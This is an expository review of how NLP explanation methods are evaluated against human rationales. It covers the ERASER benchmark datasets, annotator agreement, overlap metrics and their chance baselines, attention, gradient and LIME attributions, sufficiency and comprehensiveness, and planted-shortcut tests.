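"Weak overlap with human rationales" is an interpretation of the paper's tables. In a blog post about the benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues gave a different main finding, that no single model adapted well to the different lengths of the texts and of the rationales. In the paper, they call their measures reasonable starting points and prefer the term "results board" to "leaderboard", since no single measure determines which model is best.

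### The seven datasets

The texts range from a sentence or two to whole medical articles. The share of tokens in the table is for the training data.

| Dataset | Task | Human rationale | Average tokens per text | Share of tokens in the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome in a clinical trial? | Passages chosen by doctors | 4,761 | 1.3% |
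| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | The source passage | 3,580 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | Phrases | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Does the text support or refute a claim? | Sentences | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to the question true? | Sentences | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a commonsense question | Words and phrases | 28 | 26.6% |
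| e-SNLI | How does the second sentence relate to the first? | Words | 16 | 27.3% |

DeYoung and colleagues reused annotations where they could, and these had been made for various purposes. Lehman and Barzilay (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, wanted to help people who extract findings from long trial reports. *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020), a later extension that largely followed the same procedure, had one group of doctors write the questions, a second answer them, and a third verify the answers. MultiRC's creators collected its sentence annotations to check that each question really required several sentences to answer, as Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) point out in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets with human explanations.

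For BoolQ, the rationale for each question in the training data is the whole passage that came with it, about 110 tokens long, and nobody had to pick out the words that answer the question. The original dataset didn't record which version of an article it had used, so DeYoung and colleagues searched a Wikipedia archive for the closest match and dropped questions without a good one.

The two datasets with the shortest texts come from projects that also asked people to explain answers in their own words. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected CoS-E, and ERASER uses only the highlighted words from it. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, showed crowd workers a pair of sentences together with the correct label and asked them to highlight the words they considered essential to it. The rules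 depended on the label:

- If the second sentence followed from the first (entailment), workers had to highlight at least one word in the first.
- If the sentences contradicted each other, they had to highlight at least one word in each.
- If neither was the case (neutral), they could highlight words only in the second sentence.

Camburu and colleagues also encouraged workers to focus on the non-obvious elements and leave out words that the two sentences shared. The e-SNLI rationales therefore partly reflect the annotation rules. A model that compares the two sentences of a neutral pair uses both, but the human rationale can't include words from the first.

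### How much evidence the annotators left out

An exhaustive human rationale contains all the evidence for the label. If a rationale isn't exhaustive, a model can select valid evidence and lose points because the annotator didn't mark it. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, typical instructions encourage annotators to mark enough evidence and keep it short, but don't encourage them to mark all of it.

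DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for new exhaustive annotations on part of the test data. Two fluent English speakers annotated all 200 film reviews in the test set, taking about five minutes per review. Medical professionals annotated 125 trial reports, averaging 31 minutes per report. Crowd workers annotated 199 BoolQ articles, taking about 21 minutes and earning $1.50 per article. DeYoung and colleagues had expected this task to be quicker and say they did not intend the hourly pay to be so low.

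The validation data suggest that the original annotators left well over half of the evidence unmarked in both datasets. The ordinary rationales cover 7.5% of the film reviews, while the exhaustive ones cover 19.1%. For the trial reports, the share rises from 1.4% to 4.5%, and the number of marked passages per question rises from 1.3 to 5. The ordinary and exhaustive figures come from different sets of documents, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

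FEVER has no exhaustive rationales. DeYoung and colleagues consider those of MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI "more or less" exhaustive already, which is doubtful for e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues required workers to justify every new part of the second sentence only for entailment, and accepted a single reason for the other two labels. When they graded 1,000 of the written explanations, entailment had the highest error rate, almost 20%, partly because workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons. They graded the explanations rather than the highlights, but workers had to build the explanations from the words they had highlighted.

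### How well people agree with each other

DeYoung and colleagues measured how much human annotators' rationales overlap with each other, which helps in judging how well a model's rationales match a person's. They did this for six of the seven datasets, using Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) and token F1.

| Dataset | Kappa | Token F1 | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 0.617 | 199 |
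| CoS-E | 0.619 | 0.654 | 100 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.712 | 0.799 | 96 |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.749 | 99 |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 0.799 | 9,807 |
| FEVER | 0.854 | 0.871 | 24 |

DeYoung et al. (2020) give no figure for annotator agreement on Evidence Inference because only one expert annotated each report. They expected agreement between experts to be high but had not yet tested it.

These numbers measure agreement in two different ways. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the team annotated some texts themselves and compared their annotations with the existing rationales. For the other three datasets, they compared each annotator with the majority vote of all the annotators of that text. Each annotator's own marks count towards that majority, so agreement appears higher than it would between two independent people.

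The effect is clearest on the film reviews, where only two people voted. Recall, the share of the majority's tokens that an individual had also marked, was 0.989. A value near 1 is expected if a token needed both votes, because each annotator would then have marked every token in the majority rationale. Precision, the share of an individual's tokens that are in the majority rationale, was 0.693. If both people marked about the same number of tokens, the F1 between them is also about 0.693, so two people seem to agree at roughly 0.7 on film reviews, rather than 0.8.

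The FEVER figure of 0.854 comes from only 24 texts. FEVER annotators also choose whole sentences, so two people who choose the same sentence agree on every token in it. Agreement on individual words is harder. People still agree with each other fairly well on all six datasets, so their disagreements alone can't explain a token F1 of 0.3 between a model and a person.

### The measures of overlap and what chance would score

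Besides token F1, DeYoung and colleagues use two main measures of overlap. One compares whole phrases, or spans, instead of individual tokens. A model's span $r_i$ counts as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with at least one human span $h_j$:

$$\max_j \frac{|r_i \cap h_j|}{|r_i \cup h_j|} > 0.5$$

Precision is the share of the model's spans that are correct, recall is the share of the human spans that the model found, and IOU F1 is the F1 of the two. If a person marked a seven-word phrase, a model that selects four consecutive words of it gets full credit, since 4/7 is above one half, but a model that selects only the most important word gets none.

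Token F1 and IOU F1 require a definite set of selected tokens. For methods that only score tokens, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). They take the top-scoring token as the rationale, then the top two, and so on, and compute precision and recall against the human rationale each time. The area is 1 if every human-marked token ranks above every unmarked one.

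The lowest sensible score for token F1 or AUPRC is above zero on all of these datasets. If people marked a share $s$ of the tokens, the expected share of marked tokens at the top of a random ranking is also $s$. Its precision is therefore about $s$ at every cut-off, and so is its AUPRC. People marked about 18% of the tokens in MultiRC, and a random ranking had an AUPRC of 0.186. An AUPRC of 0.24 is so close to this baseline that it is poor on MultiRC, but it would be impressive on the trial reports, where $s$ is 0.013.

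On very short texts, a random ranking scores somewhat higher than $s$. If a person marked one of two words, half of all rankings put it first and get a perfect score, and the other half still get partial credit. This may partly explain why random rankings scored 0.594 on CoS-E. Another reason may be that the human rationale covers 27% of the question and answers together, but probably a much larger share of the question alone.

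Token F1 has a baseline too. A random selection of a share $q$ of the tokens has an expected precision of $s$ and an expected recall of $q$, so its F1 is roughly

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2sq}{s+q}$$

This score rises with $q$ and reaches $2s/(1+s)$ when the selection is the entire text. For the exhaustively annotated film reviews, where $s = 0.19$, that maximum is about 0.32. DeYoung and colleagues don't report this baseline, but it affects how to interpret some of their results.

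### Models that select before they predict

DeYoung and colleagues rebuilt one of their select-then-predict models from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's, using BERT for both the selector and the predictor. They trained one version on labels alone and another in which the selector is also penalized when its choice differs from the human rationale. Comparing the two versions shows how much the model's overlap with human rationales depends on that penalty.

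| Dataset | Trained on | Task score | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Labels only | 0.903 | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| e-SNLI | Labels and human rationales | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| Movie Reviews | Labels only | 0.920 | 0.012 | 0.322 |
| Movie Reviews | Labels and human rationales | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| MultiRC | Labels and human rationales | 0.655 | 0.271 | 0.456 |
| CoS-E | Labels and human rationales | 0.477 | 0.255 | 0.331 |

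The task score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 averaged over the classes for the others.

The clearest case is e-SNLI. The model trained without human rationales classified sentence pairs only 1.4 points worse than the one trained with them, but its token F1 was 0.379 instead of 0.692. Good predictions evidently didn't require the words people had marked. At least two quite different ways of choosing words lead to about 90% on this task, and training on labels does little to favor the human one.

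The model's overlap score of 0.379 is close to what selecting every token would score, but whether it is higher or lower depends on how many words people marked. With the 27.3% that DeYoung and colleagues report, selecting every token would score about 0.43. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025), which uses the same annotations for entailment and contradiction, puts the share of highlighted words at 18%, and selecting every token would then score only about 0.31. The two shares may differ because ERASER stores the two sentences of a pair as separate documents and reports the share for each "relevant" document, which might exclude sentences without any marks.

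The model can't have selected everything in most pairs, though. The human spans in e-SNLI average 1.8 tokens, so a selection that covers a whole sentence would rarely match one by more than half, and IOU F1 would be close to zero. It was 0.261, so at least some of the model's choices closely matched human ones.

On film reviews, it is harder to dismiss the possibility that the label-only model selected nearly all the text. Its token F1 of 0.322 is almost exactly the score for selecting the entire review, and its IOU F1 was only 0.012. Selecting nearly everything would produce these scores, but so would selecting isolated words from inside long phrases that humans had marked. DeYoung and colleagues don't report how many tokens their models selected, so readers can't tell which happened. If the rationales were nearly complete reviews, the low overlap would not show which words the model needed.

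Training on human rationales also helped less here than on e-SNLI. It raised IOU F1 to 0.124 but lowered token F1 to 0.285. The model selected phrases closer in extent to the human ones, but it didn't cover the marked words better overall, possibly because it learned from the original rationales while DeYoung and colleagues tested it on the exhaustive ones, which cover much more of each review.

The label-only models for MultiRC and CoS-E scored exactly zero on both measures of overlap. DeYoung and colleagues believe that training had failed. Selecting a token is a yes-or-no decision, which provides no gradient to learn from, so the method instead samples selections and reinforces those that led to good predictions. This is a noisy way to learn, and a selector can get stuck choosing nothing useful. The zeros therefore shouldn't count as evidence of a difference between models and people.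 However, the models' task scores, 0.652 on MultiRC and 0.476 on CoS-E, were practically the same as those of the models trained on human rationales, so a good choice of tokens seems to have contributed very little to the predictions on these two datasets.

The paper also tests pipelines, which train a selector on human rationales and then train a separate predictor on the selected text. With BERT in both stages, token F1 was about 0.8 on FEVER, about 0.4 on MultiRC and a little under 0.5 on Evidence Inference, but below 0.15 on BoolQ and the film reviews. These selectors choose whole sentences, which suits FEVER because people chose sentences there too. The FEVER score is not far below the human agreement of 0.871. In the film reviews, the original human phrases average fewer than eight tokens, so most of a correctly chosen sentence can count as wrong.

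For every model that first selects words and then predicts from them, DeYoung et al. report overlap with human rationales but no sufficiency or comprehensiveness scores, because they regard these models as faithful by design. Low comprehensiveness scores might still have revealed that the selector was encoding the label in its choice of words. The e-SNLI result therefore shows that a selection can support accurate predictions without matching human rationales well, but not that the selected words were the real evidence.

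### Attribution methods

The other half of the results concerns ordinary classifiers that read the full text. DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset, with a recurrent network and an attention layer on top of BERT. For the three datasets that needed the most computation, they replaced BERT with GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. All these models predate today's large language models, which may give different results.

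The preprint compares two ways of scoring tokens, attention weights and simple gradients. It applies both to the same classifier, so differences in their results can't come from differences in task performance. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, it takes the top-ranked tokens from each method, up to roughly the average length of a human rationale.

| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: gradient | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: gradient | Sufficiency: attention | Sufficiency: gradient |
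|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.009 | −0.022 | −0.079 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | −0.001 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.104 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.467 | 0.441 | 0.091 | 0.113 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| FEVER | 0.617 | 0.271 | −0.011 | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.077 |
| MultiRC | 0.240 | 0.224 | 0.145 | 0.164 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| CoS-E | 0.607 | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.196 |
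| e-SNLI | 0.394 | 0.418 | 0.115 | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.419 |

Lower scores are better for sufficiency, and higher scores are better for the other measures. Gradients had the better comprehensiveness score on all seven datasets, while attention agreed better with people on six. On those six, choosing the method that agreed better with people would have meant choosing the one with the worse comprehensiveness score. Gradients had the better sufficiency score on four datasets and attention on three, so neither method is clearly better on that measure. Many of the differences are small, and the table has no margins of error.

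The conference paper adds LIME and a random ranking. It also averages the faithfulness scores over several cut-offs instead of using one, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table. For example, attention's comprehensiveness on MultiRC is 0.145 in the preprint and 0.036 in the conference paper.

On MultiRC, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.213, about six times that of attention. Deleting the tokens that LIME ranked highest therefore reduced the classifier's confidence far more than deleting those that attention ranked highest. But LIME's ranking matched the human annotations less closely, with an AUPRC of 0.208 against 0.244 for attention. The random ranking scored 0.186, so the tokens LIME ranked highest were hardly more likely than others to be in the sentences people had marked.

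CoS-E is a more extreme case, since LIME's AUPRC of 0.544 was below the random ranking's 0.594. LIME therefore tended to rank the human-marked words slightly lower than chance would. Gradients were also below chance, at 0.585, and attention was barely above it, at about 0.61. Without the random ranking for comparison, LIME's 0.544 would suggest a fairly plausible explanation, much better than the 0.208 on MultiRC.

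The results on FEVER and e-SNLI go the other way, with LIME leading the other methods in both comprehensiveness and agreement with people. There is therefore no general trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. How the two relate depends on the dataset and on what the classifier learned from it. LIME also has an advantage in the comprehensiveness test because both work by deleting words. This may account for some of its lead, but it can't explain why LIME agreed better with people on two datasets and worse on others.

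The researchers cut each method's token ranking at lengths fixed in advance, whether or not the classifier still made the same prediction, so none of these experiments finds the smallest set of tokens that keeps the prediction. On e-SNLI, the prediction must often have changed. Attention's sufficiency score was 0.622 in the preprint, and probabilities can't exceed 1, so the average probability of the originally predicted class was at most 0.378 when the classifier saw only the rationale. The film reviews come closer to showing rationales that keep the prediction but overlap weakly with human annotations. Attention's top 10% of tokens preserved nearly all of the classifier's confidence, with a sufficiency score of 0.035, while its ranking had an AUPRC of only 0.467 against human rationales. But the sufficiency score is an average, so the label may have changed on some reviews, and the AUPRC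 measures the whole ranking rather than the top 10%.

### Attention's strange success on long documents

Attention's AUPRC was 0.506 on Evidence Inference and 0.525 on BoolQ. These look like some of the best results in the table, given that people marked only 1.3% and 6.6% of the tokens. Gradients scored 0.020 and 0.072 for the same classifiers, about what a random ranking would get. It would be surprising if attention had found the evidence in documents of thousands of tokens, especially on Evidence Inference, where the classifier's task score was only 0.428.

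DeYoung and colleagues don't appear to have trained the attention weights on human rationales, which would have explained this result. The appendix doesn't mention any such training. It describes these classifiers as essentially the same as the predictor in the select-then-predict model and otherwise gives only their training settings. The main text's phrase "(per-token) relevance predictions" is ambiguous, but the comprehensiveness scores of 0.001 and −0.001 also suggest that the weights weren't trained this way. Deleting the tokens with the most attention made practically no difference to the prediction, which would be odd if attention had learned to concentrate on the evidence.

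The scores may instead be an artifact of how software computes the area. Suppose the attention layer gives every token the same weight. There is then no ranking, and the only possible selection is the whole text, with a recall of 1 and a precision of $s$. By convention, the curve also has a starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. If the software joins these two points with a straight line, the area is

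$$\frac{1+s}{2}$$

which is above one half even though the weights contain no information. ferret, a separate library that reimplements ERASER's measures of overlap, computes the area with straight lines in this way. The documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a popular machine-learning library, warns that this method "can be too optimistic".

With the shares in the training data, the formula gives 0.507 for Evidence Inference and 0.533 for BoolQ, close to the reported 0.506 and 0.525. It gives 0.600 for FEVER, the third dataset with a GloVe classifier, where the preprint reports 0.617. The match isn't exact, but the formula needs the shares in the test data, which DeYoung and colleagues don't report. Attention's comprehensiveness was also close to zero on all three datasets, as it would be if the order of the tokens were arbitrary. This evidence is circumstantial,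 and only the original attention weights could confirm that the order was arbitrary. The FEVER result changed in the conference paper, where attention agreed with people less than LIME did.

Any comparison between attention and gradients is safer without these three classifiers. On the remaining four datasets, attention had a higher AUPRC than gradients on three, by 0.016 to 0.026, and a lower one on e-SNLI, by 0.024, but gradients had the better comprehensiveness score on all four.

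## Why human-marked evidence differs from the tokens the model needs

DeYoung and colleagues used human rationales as the standard and measured how closely models matched them. Researchers can also test human rationales against a model by giving it only the words that people marked and checking whether its prediction stays the same. If people marked all the evidence and the model uses the same evidence, human rationales should get good sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores.

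### Running models on the words people marked

Carton and colleagues tried this on six datasets. Four are in ERASER: the film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. The other two are WikiAttack, the collection of Wikipedia comments with personal attacks, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short snippets from film reviews. SST's annotators had rated the sentiment of every phrase instead of highlighting words, so Carton and colleagues built rationales from the phrases with a stronger rating than any smaller phrase inside them.

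They trained four types of model: logistic regression, random forests (many decision trees whose predictions are combined), an LSTM (a recurrent network) and RoBERTa (a pretrained transformer). RoBERTa was the most accurate, but on five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests.

Weaker models' higher scores don't mean that better models use evidence further from what people mark, because a weak model is seldom confident and its predicted probability can't fall far when text is removed. On SST, logistic regression often produced probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7. If a model gives its predicted class 0.6 on the full text and 0.5 on no text, even an empty rationale lowers the probability by only 0.1. When Carton and colleagues rescaled the scores by this difference between full text and no text, called the null difference,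 the weaker models lost their general advantage.

RoBERTa's comprehensiveness scores were between 0.3 and 0.5, much higher than those of the older models, so it used at least some of the marked words. Both scores kept fluctuating during training after accuracy levelled off. The human marks stayed the same, so these changes came entirely from the model.

An example from Carton and colleagues shows how a human rationale can fail. A FEVER text states that *No Way Out* is Puff Daddy's debut album and that it came out on July 1, 1997. The claim to check is that *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator left the album title out of the rationale, which scored 0.005 for sufficiency on a scale where 1 is best. Carton and colleagues attribute the low score to the annotator's omission of necessary information.

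In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch with a pencil in his hand in the first sentence and is "laying down" on the couch in the second. The human rationale is "sits" and "laying", which scored 0.002 for sufficiency and 0.999 for comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues blame the model for not learning that the two words conflict. But the annotator may also have left something out, because sitting and lying only conflict if both sentences are about the same man. The high comprehensiveness score shows that the prediction depended on the marked words, while the low sufficiency score shows that they weren't enough without some of the others.

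### Accuracy on the marked words alone

A drop in probability doesn't always change the answer, so Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy. They trained RoBERTa on full texts, then tested it on full texts and on human rationales alone. They also trained and tested a second version on rationales alone. On four of the six datasets, accuracy was higher in at least one of the two rationale-only tests than in the full-text test.

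Sufficiency predicted these results poorly. It was about 0.85 on both MultiRC and SST, but giving the ordinary model rationales instead of full texts raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST. Removing distracting sentences can apparently make a model less confident but more accurate. Based on accuracy, Carton and colleagues rate the human rationales as strong for FEVER, MultiRC and the film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and WikiAttack.

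Training on rationales improved accuracy on rationale-only text for four datasets, most clearly for e-SNLI. Carton and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign for teaching models with human explanations. However, the e-SNLI annotators knew the label when they chose the words, so their choice can reveal it. Their rationales cover close to 40% of the tokens for entailment but only 16% for neutral pairs, and the rules barred them from marking anything in the first sentence of a neutral pair. A model trained on these fragments could learn to answer "neutral" whenever the first sentence is missing. The selector in a select-then-predict model can also learn to encode the label in its choice of tokens, but here the annotation rules create the code.

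### Shortcuts

When a model has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on its training data but not more widely, its prediction may depend on words that nobody marked. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB, a large collection of film reviews, largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, give a similar example of a review that calls an actor "a talentless pretty boy" and ends with "Rating: 4/10". The token "10" had the highest attribution score, 0.869. A reader might mark the rating too, but would expect the complaints to affect the prediction.

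If you suspect that the model relies on the rating, you can change it to 9/10, leave the complaints in place and see whether the prediction flips. To discover a shortcut you don't already suspect, you need an attribution method that reliably ranks it near the top, but different methods give different rankings. In one example from Bastings and colleagues, four methods scored the words in a sentence to explain the same prediction by a BERT model. One gave "eastwood" the highest score, one gave it a middling score, and two gave it the lowest.

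### Planting the evidence

Bastings and colleagues found a way to check attribution methods without asking people which words matter. They planted shortcuts in the training data, so they knew which tokens the model had to use. They worked with short film-review snippets (SST-2, a version of SST with two labels), IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and they planted three kinds of rule in each:

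- **Single token:** one invented token always means label 0, and another always means label 1.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

To make a synthetic example, they inserted the tokens at random positions in a real text and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put single tokens into some of the ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't treat an odd token by itself as a signal.

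They then verified that the model had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict these labels. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

An attribution method should rank the planted tokens first. If a rule uses $k$ tokens, the measure is the average share of them among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens:

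$$p@k = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \bigl|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}_k(x)\bigr|$$

where $D$ is the set of test texts. The table gives the results on IMDB. Integrated gradients is a method that averages gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
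|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method was best for both models. The length of the gradient found nearly all the planted tokens in BERT but only half of those in the LSTM's two-token rules. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length cut BERT's scores on IMDB to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. For the LSTM, gradient times input scored perfectly on the single-token rule but did worse on the harder rules.

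In these texts, a perfectly faithful explanation would share no tokens with a human rationale, because annotators would mark opinions and insults and ignore meaningless invented tokens. An explanation that wrongly highlighted "terrible" would match the human rationale better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that planted shortcuts provide a known answer about what a model relies on, which human rationales alone cannot provide.

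Bastings and colleagues acknowledge limits to the experiment, including its restriction to English texts with two possible labels. Each result also comes from a single training run. The invented tokens settle the label outright, whereas the evidence in a real review is weaker and spread over many words, so a method that finds one decisive token may still rank many weak ones badly.

Some of the mismatch between people and models may come from the attribution method. Kamp, Bakker and Blok tested six methods on BERT and ModernBERT, a newer version, after training both models on 20-token sequences with random labels. The models had nothing to learn, so over thousands of sequences the top-scoring token should have been equally likely to appear at any position. But simple gradients strongly favored certain positions, such as the start of the sequence in ModernBERT. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness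 were close to zero for all six methods, so they did not identify the biased one. That makes sense because a model that has learned nothing gives much the same output whichever token you delete.

### Several pieces of evidence for the same label

In the Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, but the model could still detect an attack from the other. If an attribution method picks the unmarked insult, its overlap with the human rationale is zero even though both choices are correct. The effect is less extreme but still large on longer texts. Suppose a review contains ten equally clear opinions, the annotator marks five, and the attribution method picks five at random. The two selections share 2.5 opinions on average, which gives an F1 of about 0.5 even though neither selection is wrong.

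To detect redundant evidence, you can run the model on the human rationale alone and then on its own rationale alone. If it keeps its prediction both times, either set of words is enough. Deleting only one set should then have little effect on the prediction, while deleting both should change it unless the remaining text contains more evidence.

Carton and colleagues estimated how common redundancy is within human rationales by randomly deleting more and more of the marked words. On the film-review, SST and WikiAttack datasets, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell fast, which is the pattern they expect from redundancy.

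On e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness mostly fell slowly, which suggests that the marked words work only in combination. This is expected for MultiRC, whose questions require several sentences to answer. On FEVER, both scores fell quickly. Under the paper's scheme, that indicates a rationale with few unnecessary words, but the paper's text attributes the result to irrelevance.

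### Sentences, phrases and single words

FEVER and MultiRC annotators marked whole sentences, but a model may need only a couple of words from a sentence. If it picks two words from a marked 20-word sentence, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.1, for an F1 of 0.18. A model that picks two words from an unmarked sentence gets an F1 of 0, so the scores differ, but both are low. Reporting precision separately, or checking whether the model's words come from marked sentences, is more informative.

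Tokens can also be smaller than the units people mark. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) found that gradient-based methods often highlighted word fragments, while LIME, which scored whole words, often missed parts of compound slurs. Agreement with human rationales varied with the dataset and with the rule for turning scores into a mask.

People don't have a fixed preferred unit either. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, asked some crowd workers to mark important "words" and others to mark important "parts" of a text. The wording made no consistent difference to how much they marked. But when the instructions included examples, workers who saw complete phrases marked significantly more than workers who saw only key words. The length of a human rationale therefore depends partly on the examples annotators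 are shown.

### Labels that rest on missing evidence

Sometimes a label is correct because something is absent. WikiAttack's annotators marked personal attacks, which made up 35% of the tokens in comments with attacks but under 5% in harmless ones. An attribution method that always returns the top 10% of tokens will select some from a harmless comment too, and if the human rationale is empty, the overlap is zero whichever tokens the method picks.

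Kamp, Bakker and Blok trained BERT and ModernBERT to recognise causal statements in three-sentence texts, in which either all the sentences were causal or none were. Both models reached F1 scores above 0.98. On causal texts, LIME mostly picked sensible verbs for BERT, such as "produce" and "increases". On non-causal texts, the attribution methods picked more function words and punctuation marks, because no particular word makes a text non-causal.

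Breaking overlap down by class can reveal this problem. So can running the model on an empty input, which shows its default label, such as "no attack". Defaults also distort comparisons between classes. On FEVER, deleting the human rationale reduced RoBERTa's confidence more for "refutes" than for "supports", but normalization evened out the difference. Carton and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's bias towards one answer.

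Annotation rules can hide a lack of evidence for a label. Chiang and Lee rejected any annotation with no marked words, although they had selected texts whose labels were easy to tell. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, let annotators call a sentence neutral so that they wouldn't have to justify a sentiment they didn't see. The annotators also chose their own labels, whereas most projects supply the correct label and ask for reasons. An annotator who disagrees with a supplied label has to look for evidence that might have convinced someone else.

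### Different instructions and different annotators

Chiang and Lee show that human annotations also depend on how workers are chosen. They selected 100 texts each from CoS-E and SST-2 and had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, annotate each text. Among workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations were empty, even though the instructions warned that empty annotations would be rejected. With approval rates above 95%, this fell to about 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word or a random selection of punctuation and function words. Chiang and Lee therefore picked reliable workers by hand before comparing instructions.

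When the instructions asked for words that "support" the sentiment, workers marked 36% of each SST-2 review on average, and 21% of the marked words were common words such as "the". Another version asked them to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident about the answer. On both datasets, this version produced the shortest rationales and the smallest share of common words.

Under the second version, annotators judge roughly what a comprehensiveness score measures for a model, which should make the comparison fairer. But they still consider words one at a time, so a careful annotator might mark neither of two insults because each makes the other unnecessary. Chiang and Lee also found that some attribution methods matched human annotations better under particular instructions, so a method's plausibility score can depend on how the annotation guidelines are worded.

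Even with the same instructions, people mark different words as evidence. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on rationales in two hate-speech datasets using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.49 for HateXplain, a set of English social media posts, and 0.62 for HateBRXplain, which contains Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports 0.84 for rationales on SST-2, but the two people involved were checking rationales that a language model had written, so they had a common starting point.

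The overlap between a model's explanations and human marks also depends on how researchers combine the annotators' marks. On HateBRXplain, Muscato and colleagues trained one model on the majority's labels and marks, and another on graded versions that preserved disagreement. The models were about equally accurate, at 90.4% and 89.6%, but their explanations matched the human marks to very different degrees, with token F1 scores of 0.745 and 0.322. Each result comes from one random seed, so some of the difference may be noise.

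You can separate disagreement among annotators from their disagreement with the model by comparing the model's rationale with each annotator's individually. If its overlap with each one is about as high as the annotators' overlap with each other, the model differs from them no more than another annotator would.

### Training models to use human rationales

If a model performs poorly because it relies on the wrong words, training it to use the marked ones should help. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tried this with four models of 110 to 160 million parameters: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. The last two are language models that read only from left to right. The training loss was

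$$L = L_{\text{task}}(y, \hat y) + L_{\text{attention}}(a, \hat a)$$

where the second term penalises the difference between the human mask $a$ and the attention weights $\hat a$ in the model's last layer. The researchers needed rationales only for training, and tested the models on ordinary texts.

The tasks came in 14 versions. In AURC-8, the model decides whether a sentence contains an argument, either on topics from the training data or on new ones. HateXplain has two versions, one using every word marked by any annotator (union) and one using only words marked by all of them (intersection). In eight further tasks, the model decides whether a sentence contains a certain grammatical phrase or type of name, and the relevant words are the rationale. The table gives the F1 after training with rationales divided by the F1 after training without them, averaged over three runs. A value above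 1 means that rationales improved F1.

| Task | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, same topics | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Arguments, new topics | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| HateXplain, union | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| HateXplain, intersection | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
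| Grammatical phrases (four tasks) | 1.00–1.03 | 0.98–1.03 | 0.95–1.05 | 0.95–1.04 |
| Names (four tasks) | 0.99–1.01 | 1.00–1.03 | 0.98–1.02 | 1.00–1.03 |

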